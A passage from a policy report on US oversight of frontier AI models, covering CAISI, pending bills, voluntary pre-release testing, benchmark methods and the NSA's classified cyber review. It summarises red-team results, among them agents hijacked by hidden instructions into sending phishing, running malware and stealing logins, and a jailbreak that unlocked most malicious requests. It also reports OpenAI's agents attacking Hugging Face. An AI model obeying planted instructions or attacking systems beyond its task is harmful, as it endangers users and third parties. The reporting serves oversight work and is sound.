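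Members of both parties complained. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, but Budd (2026), a Republican senator, had written on 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios about the halt. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five Senate Democrats asked on 3 August for an unclassified explanation of how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. Two days later Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Bessent about unreleased models. It had taken several days to identify OpenAI's agents as responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), from his office, urged the administration to consider steps to learn more about such models. Published assessments would have answered few of Banks's questions, because a developer can use a model internally for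 months before CAISI sees it.

The halt has not reduced what CAISI knows. But members of Congress, and agencies not involved in handling the executive order, can no longer simply read its findings on American models, and outside researchers cannot check its methods for mistakes.

### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this to The Information, a news site. The site's source at the Commerce Department said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

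On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that CAISI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's independence was only ever a custom, as no statute protects its director, findings or name, although the AP describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department.

Critics of the new arrangement fear that political staff will alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. If staff soften a warning, the officials who receive it will know less than the testers who wrote it. Informal reporting makes this hard to detect because it may leave no document for Congress to request. Developers may also show CAISI less, or show it later, if they fear that national security officials will slow them down. AI analysts told the Journal in June that the same fear could lead companies to change their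 release plans.

Supporters think that a center closer to the President would gain prominence and perhaps money. They have a point about prominence, because CAISI had little influence as part of the Commerce Department. In June the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI had apparently tested the model in question a few days earlier, and Fall received a briefing on its capabilities, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little effect on the decision. Bessent, Sacks, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders had far more influence.

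More of CAISI's findings may now reach the President's advisers, while fewer reach anyone else. So far there is stronger evidence that CAISI has lost independence than that it has gained funding. The White House has already removed a director and stopped most publication, but the Associated Press reported in November that the budget was still $10 million, without the hoped-for increase.

The Super Intelligence Force adds another body to an already crowded field. Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it and also appointed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to TechRadar, the Force has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, and is to review how AI companies report breaches and hacks. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement on 4 October, though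 the White House may extend the work or transfer it to another body. With better breach reporting, officials would learn what had gone wrong in a training run, but companies could still leave runs without incidents unreported.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology nonprofit, wondered what role remains for government testers if the largest companies are also to hire outside evaluators. The best argument for government testing by CAISI is that a company can limit a hired evaluator's access or dismiss it, but the company can also limit CAISI's access as long as the agreements are voluntary.

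### Bills to put CAISI into law

CAISI exists because two administrations chose to have it, and a later one could close it. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into statute. The bill would also authorize $20 million a year, although Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill.

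Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer instead cites a House rule that capped the authorization at $20 million.

A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it would not by itself protect a director from dismissal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that, with the extra money, CAISI could do roughly what it does now, but a little better. CAISI would still depend on developers to volunteer their models.

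The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is more ambitious. It would authorize $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and make it responsible for licensing private auditors. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. This requirement could improve the government's visibility more than the money would, because CAISI would oversee people who regularly see inside the companies. Most Democrats found the draft's preemption of state law too broad. By July, Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

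Some lawmakers would move CAISI out of Commerce, to the Department of Energy, State or War (formerly Defense). They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting growth conflicts with finding dangers in AI products. Energy is a good candidate because it has national security resources and already works with AI companies on supercomputing. H.R. 9363 would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, but only to another part of Commerce.

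In September, Obernolte, Trahan and eight other members urged House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. The House was about to leave for a recess that would last through the midterm elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. H.R. 9363 appears to have gone no further by December. If the bill has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

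## Voluntary testing agreements and what the tests have shown

Five developers have publicly agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute, and the government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Government testers can now query unreleased models directly, which Executive Order 14110 never allowed them to do. But none of the announced terms requires a company to tell anyone that it is about to start a training run.

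### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set out how the institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. The institute therefore could not sue a company that failed to send a model.

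NIST presented the agreements as building on Executive Order 14110 and on promises developers had made to the Biden administration, but the agreements outlasted both the order and the administration. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with the other three companies and reported that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements now cover evaluation before and after release, as well as other research, and they support testing in classified environments.

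The legal form of the 2026 agreements is not public, and NIST calls them only "agreements". NIST lists two different instruments that CAISI has used with other partners: a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, and a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software. Federal laboratories use the second kind for joint research, and it can include binding terms on confidentiality and the ownership of results. Even if the companies' agreements took that form, they would not necessarily require the companies to hand over any particular model.

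The announcements also do not specify how long testers have access, what CAISI may pass to other agencies, how long it may keep the results or how a company can leave. Leaving is presumably easy, since a company bound only by a memorandum can stop sending models. In August Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal of documentation about the agreements from public view. Freedom of information requests may not reveal these terms either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents on the separate voluntary framework for cyber testing, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

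Neither announcement names Meta or Amazon, both of which train large general-purpose models. Tom's Hardware concluded in May that every major American frontier developer now took part, but that depends on who counts as major. Meta and Amazon may have unannounced agreements, and the White House's removal of the May announcement suggests that it does not always want such agreements known. A new company that reached the frontier quickly would also start with no agreement. Under the rule proposed in 2024, any American company planning a run above 10²⁶ operations would have had to notify the government without being asked.

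The arrangement has proved more durable than its voluntary status suggests. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement during a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk in March. Anthropic was still willing to show its models to another part of the government.

### How CAISI tests a model

No public definition of a "major new model" exists, so the developer is the first to decide which models qualify and when they are ready. Testers usually receive a late checkpoint, but the model is not always about to be released. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had evaluated state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased.

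The fullest public account of how CAISI accesses the models it tests is in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares that Chinese model with American ones. CAISI queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through a cloud-based API, a software interface to a model running on someone else's machines. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers.

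Testers who download a model's weights know exactly which model they have and can repeat a test whenever they like. Through an API, they send questions and receive answers, and they rely on the company to tell them which model is answering. API access protects the company's weights, because the government never holds a copy. Testing in a classified environment may need a different arrangement, perhaps with a copy of the model on a government network, which officials would then have to guard.

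Testers also need to know which safeguards are active. System-level safeguards are separate programs, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the model learned in training. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards disabled but the trained refusals still in place. A model that could write an attack but refuses therefore gets the same score as one that can't. According to NIST, developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so some unpublished tests may have removed more of them.

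The models then attempt benchmark tasks. In ExploitBench, a public benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It has to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark covers 41 flaws and awards credit for up to 16 achievements, ranging from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code. CTF-Archive consists of 285 hard hacking puzzles. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so a developer is unlikely to have trained its model on the answers.

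Each model works through the same basic agent program and has a fixed budget. For CTF-Archive and PortBench this is one million weighted tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word):

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Total input has such a small weight because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. An agent that writes 400,000 tokens, reads a million different ones and takes in ten million including repeats uses 400,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens. A common budget makes the comparison fair, but the scores are not an upper limit on what a model can do, because a patient attacker could use much more than a million tokens on one target.

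CAISI combines the results with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' capabilities and the tasks' difficulties together, using all the results. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In the evaluation it published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and China's DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

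Small choices in the setup can change a model's scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. A tester given an unfamiliar model a few days before launch, with no published results to reproduce, needs the developer's engineers to explain how to get its best performance.

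### Who else takes part

CAISI cannot judge every danger alone. Someone testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, for example, may need a security clearance just to mark the answers. In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring in such people. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding members:

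- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

CAISI chairs the taskforce, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The members develop tests, assess risks together and conduct joint red-teaming exercises on subjects from pathogens to conventional military capabilities. They may also take part in CAISI's evaluations of companies' models. The NSA thus belonged to a civilian-led testing group a year and a half before Executive Order 14409 required its director to help develop a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. How much each agency learns about a particular model is not public.

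The developer also receives the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI learned this way in 2025 about the weaknesses in their safety filters that Charnock and colleagues describe. The government could not have found those weaknesses by reading a company's report on its own filters.

There is little evidence of this kind from more recent American testing. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, partly because it has a smaller staff. It may also have privately reported flaws that the companies left out of their documents.

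### Published results

CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, and those tests account for most of what it has published. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity than the best DeepSeek model.

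The difference in security was starker. In one test, testers hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working for its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

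GLM-5.2 did much better less than a year later. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, delivered through emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI's automated system, which tries new attacks on each model, needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most requests that were plainly malicious. But in ten ExploitBench tasks it never refused to work on an exploit, apparently because the wording of those tasks did not sound hostile.

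CAISI's capability scores for GLM-5.2 and three American models, in percent, included these:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

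The models score about the same on the science questions but very differently on the cyber tests. The two cyber tests also rank different models first, so an official who had seen only one of them would have a misleading picture. The table gives scores for American models as well as the Chinese one, and it came out more than a month after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Despite the halt, American scores have still appeared as a comparison for a Chinese rival.

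CAISI's independent tests also found some models weaker than their developers claimed. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, but CAISI found it comparable to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on the science questions, against 96 for GPT-5.5, but only 44 percent on the private PortBench, against 78. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

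Officials need someone other than the developer to test a model, because a company has reason to make its model look strong in advertising and might prefer it to look weak when reporting dangerous capabilities to a government. The 2023 order did not provide for outside testing.

The center has some interest in American models coming out ahead, given its mission and the officials it answers to. Lutnick welcomed the first DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI committed to its benchmarks for the V4 Pro evaluation in advance to guard against picking tests that favored American models. It has also published findings less favorable to those models, such as that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks.

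The recent reports no longer cover political content. In 2025 DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, and NIST later published a similar comparison that included Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no such test. Khanna was therefore right about the gap, but the V4 Pro evaluation of 1 May had already omitted the subject before the June halt. In July CAISI and the British institute also jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

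### More than 40 evaluations

By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements 20 months earlier. That is a respectable rate for such a small office, but the number is hard to interpret because NIST did not define an evaluation. The first DeepSeek report covered seven models and could count as one evaluation or seven. NIST's wording also ties the figure to work under the companies' agreements, which would exclude the Chinese models.

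CAISI has published only a handful of reports, so outsiders know most of the 40 only as part of a total. NIST claims that the agreements ensure "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities". That may be true, but anyone without access to the unpublished findings, including most members of Congress, has to take it on trust.

Budd supports a larger role for the NSA, but he asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies build better tests. That would also help CAISI, which borrows many of its benchmarks from them. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car testing, in which federal safety officials crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set standards. CAISI does something a little like this for Chinese models, publishing findings but not setting standards. For American models,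 the public mostly learns how many tests CAISI has done.

### What a test of a late checkpoint leaves out

There is a strong argument that voluntary testing makes mandatory reporting unnecessary for learning what a model can do. The leading developers already submit their models, often with safeguards removed, and government experts learn more from a week with a model than from a company's written answers. CAISI's corrections of DeepSeek and Z.ai support this argument.

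For most other questions, testing comes too late or doesn't help. A checkpoint proves that a training run took place, but the run is usually over or nearly over by the time officials see it. CAISI staff may hear about the next run in conversation, but this knowledge depends on personal contacts, and the government loses it when the staff who have those contacts leave.

Testers also cannot work out the size of a training run from the scores. In the V4 Pro evaluation, GPT-5.4 mini, a cut-down version of an American model, scored 749 on CAISI's combined scale, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800. Their statistical margins overlap, but the closeness of the scores does not show how many operations went into training either model. Better data and training methods, or the use of a larger model as a teacher, can give a small model abilities that once required a much bigger run. A model's speed and price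 give only rough hints about its size.

Testers learn even less about a company's security by sending questions through an API. They may find that a model can break into a corporate network but still not know who at the AI company can copy the model's weights. Internal use, such as Anthropic's use of Mythos during its development, is just as hard to see. Testers can observe how the model behaves in their own environment, but the company keeps the records of what the model has done for its engineers.

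OpenAI's agreement with CAISI was almost two years old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it still took days to identify them. A reporting requirement would not necessarily have sped this up, since OpenAI itself did not know at first that its agents were responsible. Officials might have known where to look if they had been notified that a large group of agents was about to undergo cyber tests.

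### If a developer declines, delays or sends a weaker model

Developers can legally decline to submit a model. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. CAISI would notice if a developer didn't submit a widely expected model, but it could easily miss one that a company trained for internal use and never announced.

Companies that refuse testing could still face consequences, because the administration has other ways to apply pressure. It forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials, according to MeriTalk. The May agreements became public one day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory review of models before release. Negotiations presumably began earlier, so the timing does not prove that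 the companies signed to avoid a mandate. But companies that cooperate know that the government might take action if they refuse.

The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a framework set out in law. Unpredictable pressure is a poor way to obtain information because a company that cannot tell which findings will lead to a restriction has a reason to delay showing officials anything alarming.

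A company can delay testing more easily than it can refuse it, and delay is harder to prove. CTF-Archive alone could use up to 285 million weighted tokens, at one million for each of its 285 puzzles. If a company limited the testers' account to a million an hour, that benchmark could take nearly 12 days. The company would have honored its agreement, but the model might launch before the testers finished. The separate cyber framework allows up to 30 days for access before a model goes to other partners, but no comparable period is public for the CAISI agreements.

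A developer could also give CAISI a weaker version of the model than it releases, either deliberately or because it kept training the model after the test. CAISI can partly check for this by testing the public version after release and comparing the scores. In the V4 Pro evaluation, the margin of error on a model's combined score was about plus or minus 28 points, which implies a margin of roughly 40 points on the difference between two such scores if their errors are independent. A model weakened by 40 points would have about a 44 percent chance of success on a task where it previously had a 50 percent chance. CAISI would probably catch a large downgrade but might miss a modest one, or one confined to a few dangerous skills.

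Even a clear mismatch would not prove bad faith, because models often improve in the last weeks of post-training. CAISI could ask for the training records to find out, and a reporting law could require a company to keep and produce them. If the company never releases the model, there is no public version to compare.

### Cooperation and compulsion

Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that companies are more open when nobody forces them to be. Anthropic and OpenAI let testers examine non-public versions of their filters, which the 2023 order would not have entitled officials to see. A company facing legal penalties might have its lawyers answer each question as narrowly as the wording allowed. The order's interim threshold, which refers to a model that "was trained", shows how much room such wording can leave. A company might also stop looking for dangerous abilities if it had to report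 any it found.

CAISI's reputation among developers lends some support to this reply. Budd describes its experts as a trusted resource for leading AI companies. In June OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI more money and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer praised the center's testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Companies do not usually ask the government to strengthen an office they find useless or threatening. But they may also prefer CAISI because it has no power to stop a release, which makes it the least threatening tester available.

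There is no good evidence on whether companies answer more frankly under compulsory surveys or voluntary testing. Outsiders cannot compare the two because Commerce never published the replies to the compulsory survey of January 2024, and CAISI has not published most of its tests of American models. Trust also depends on people and politics, and companies may be less frank now that CAISI has lost two directors and much of its independence.

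The argument about frankness is strongest for open-ended testing, where the government needs help from a company's engineers and can't specify in advance everything it wants to know. It is much weaker for simple facts, such as whether a company plans a run above a given size next quarter, and at which site. Those questions have short answers, and a false answer would be a clear offense. A law could require companies to report such facts and leave the testing agreements as they are. Companies might cooperate less with CAISI if they resented the requirement, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements while Executive Order 14110 was in force.

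## Classified cyber assessment under the June 2026 executive order

In June 2026 President Trump created another voluntary route for agencies to examine unreleased models, separate from CAISI's agreements. It covers only cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the final decision. Companies may take part while a model is still under development, so officials could learn of a training run before it ends. Most of the arrangement is secret, including the standard the NSA uses to judge models.

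### From Mythos Preview to a 30-day window

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. The White House had apparently been considering some form of vetting since at least the spring. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, and that an early draft would have made the vetting mandatory.

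In May, Trump abandoned a draft that gave the government 90 days with a model. Government records include another draft dated 24 May, so work continued. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which set a window of up to 30 days.

The training run in the earlier worked example lasts 90 days. A company that gave officials that long would often have had to hand over the model during post-training or delay the launch of a finished product for months. Thirty days will usually fit between the end of training and the launch. The shorter window is therefore less of a burden on companies, but officials see less of the training.

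### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The three agencies had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

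The benchmark has a threshold, also classified, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives this determination to the NSA director. Read strictly, this covers only the choice of threshold, but commentators take it to include deciding whether each model is covered, and it would be odd for someone else to decide that. The director must consult several officials, including the head of CISA. Commerce and NIST are not on the list, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in the determination despite its 40-odd evaluations.

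The framework would let a developer:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends at the release to partners, which may be weeks before the public launch. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offered a week would still be within the order's terms.

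Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. Under its general provisions, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company could not rely on the order itself to challenge a designation in court or insist on a partner that officials had rejected.

### Asking about an unfinished model

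The phrase "under development" is the most useful part of the order for learning about training runs. A company that asks about an unfinished model reveals that the model exists and that its staff think it may be close to the threshold. If the company also submits checkpoints, officials can see how quickly the model is improving.

Suppose the NSA scored models on a scale like CAISI's and set its threshold at 1,200. A company submits a checkpoint that scores 1,000 and, two weeks later, another that scores 1,080. If the model kept gaining 40 points a week, it would reach the threshold in another three weeks. Capabilities seldom grow so evenly, but even a rough forecast would give officials time to ask about the security of the weights or start choosing partners.

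The company decides how much of this happens. It could ask only once, after training has ended, or describe the model without submitting a checkpoint. If the first answer is no, the order does not require the company to ask again, even though that answer can soon be out of date. OpenAI, for example, changed its view of Astra's cyber capabilities based on a few days of tests.

Because the threshold is secret, a developer can't train a model to fall just short of it, but also can't be sure when to ask for an assessment. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company that has been through the process will have a better idea of where the threshold is than a newcomer. A newcomer may also prefer not to find out, because a finding that its model meets the threshold leads to a request for access and a discussion about who may have the model.

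### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. An unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework's being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone.

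What is publicly known of its contents comes mainly from unnamed people briefed on White House meetings, who spoke to Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing for the text, summarizes their account:

- the framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either part of that description;
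- it leaves out open models altogether;
- the model under review stays in a high-security environment that logs access to it;
- the company's own employees have restricted access to the model during the 30 days;
- officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

The restriction on employees is the most surprising item. Testers often need help from those employees, so the rule presumably has exceptions. It may also have changed since the sources saw it.

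On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of participants, and the legal authority for the program. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office and three other agencies. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organizations with very different politics also urged publication of the framework in a letter.

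The National Cyber Director's office answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), by the small website Bot Mutiny, describes the office's letter and the accompanying index. It reports that the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The office withheld it partly under the exemption for national security information, which applies only to properly classified material. Either someone classified all or part of the framework after August, or the official's description to Axios was wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the records.

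Twenty-eight of the records in the index, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages to AI companies identifying partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. Several may concern the same model. The dates show that officials were approving partners more than five weeks before the framework was finished. The government also said it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies gave to the National Cyber Director. Officials therefore know a good deal about who will use certain models first. This is valuable if one of those customers is later hacked, but it doesn't help officials learn how a company trained the model.

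### GPT-5.6 and later models

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest public example of the new arrangement, although the framework did not yet exist. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before launch. It said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes both statements.

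Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. If that report is right, the restriction lasted about 12 days. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government to limit distribution. It makes that claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove.

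It is unclear whether the NSA formally designated GPT-5.6 a covered frontier model. The agencies had until 1 August to build the benchmark, so officials may have relied on CAISI's tests, OpenAI's own results or their general impression. OpenAI's announcement did not mention any information about the training run. Altman's complaint suggests that the request came after the company had planned a launch. At that stage, officials could still affect who received the model first, but they had little influence over how OpenAI trained it.

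Evidence about later models is weaker. OpenAI told the administration in August that it was delaying GPT-6 Astra. In mid-September, after OpenAI had placed Astra in its Critical category, officials were still clearing partners for at least one covered model. The index doesn't name any models, so these messages may concern Astra, another company's model or both.

### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the administration has created the functional equivalent of a licensing system. The center is a liberal think tank and a persistent critic of Trump, but the argument does not depend on its politics. The administration's arrangement partly has each feature that a licensing system normally has: a standard, an authority that decides, a product kept off the market until that decision, and some penalty for releasing it anyway.

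The NSA's threshold only identifies the models that the government wants to see. Nothing public explains what a model must do to pass the review, or whether a model can fail. The arrangement is therefore looser than a license, but companies have a harder time knowing how to satisfy officials.

Under the order, the government and the developer select partners together. The index describes partners as "cleared", which sounds more like approval than joint selection. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The index's and OpenAI's descriptions could both be accurate if officials rarely object to a name.

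OpenAI had planned a general release but held it back at the government's request, and seems to have waited for an answer. Conner treats the reported green light as making government approval a formal practice, but one news report about one model is too little evidence for that conclusion.

The order contains no penalty, but Conner sees one in the Commerce Department's export-control directive to Anthropic, which came ten days after Trump signed the order and two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. He is certain that OpenAI took note of the directive. That is very likely, but the dates alone don't show why OpenAI agreed. It might have shared the government's concern about hacking, or wanted good relations with an important customer.

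Supporters can point out that the arrangement requires little on paper. A company may decline to take part or offer less than 30 days, and if the leaks are right, developers of open models don't have to do anything. GPT-5.6 apparently cleared the process in less than half the permitted window. An early look at a dangerous model also helps defenders. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) argues that institutions could use the review period to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools, although it also raises the concern that the pause gives China time to steal from American companies or overtake them. The argument about defenders is stronger, because a hospital or a bank can patch many flaws in a month, while a delay of a few weeks for selected models is unlikely to decide a race with China.

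The order makes participation legally voluntary, which favors the supporters' view, but the events of June and July favor the critics'. A company that has a valuable launch planned and has just watched the government shut off a rival's models has much less freedom to refuse than the order's text implies.

This pressure gives the government some visibility, because a company that thinks it needs approval will tell officials about its major releases whether or not the law requires it to. But the same officials can reward friends and punish opponents without leaving a public record. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned when Trump signed the order that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Conner imagines officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election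 and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. He does not claim this has happened, but under the present secrecy outsiders would not know if it had.

Conner thinks the government should still be able to hold back a model, but he wants Congress to grant that power openly and for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure, court review and the possibility of a congressional override. The dispute is therefore more about whether officials can stop a release by private request than about whether they should ever stop one.

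### One agency sets and applies the standard

Another objection would remain even if participation were entirely voluntary. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

The choice of test could determine which models are covered. If the NSA set its threshold at 50 percent, only Mythos Preview would qualify based on CAISI's July scores on ExploitBench. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 would qualify too, and Opus 4.8 would fall short by less than two points. A scoring error or a poor agent program could also change the result. Outsiders can dispute such choices when CAISI makes them in a published report.

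There is a good reason not to publish this benchmark, since adversaries could use it to work out which exploits the government can detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this reason in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, which is otherwise severely critical of the order, but objects that the secrecy extends much further than the benchmark. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Some of the people who build a model may not learn how it scored if they lack security clearances, and many of the people who defend the power grid or the banks will not learn either.

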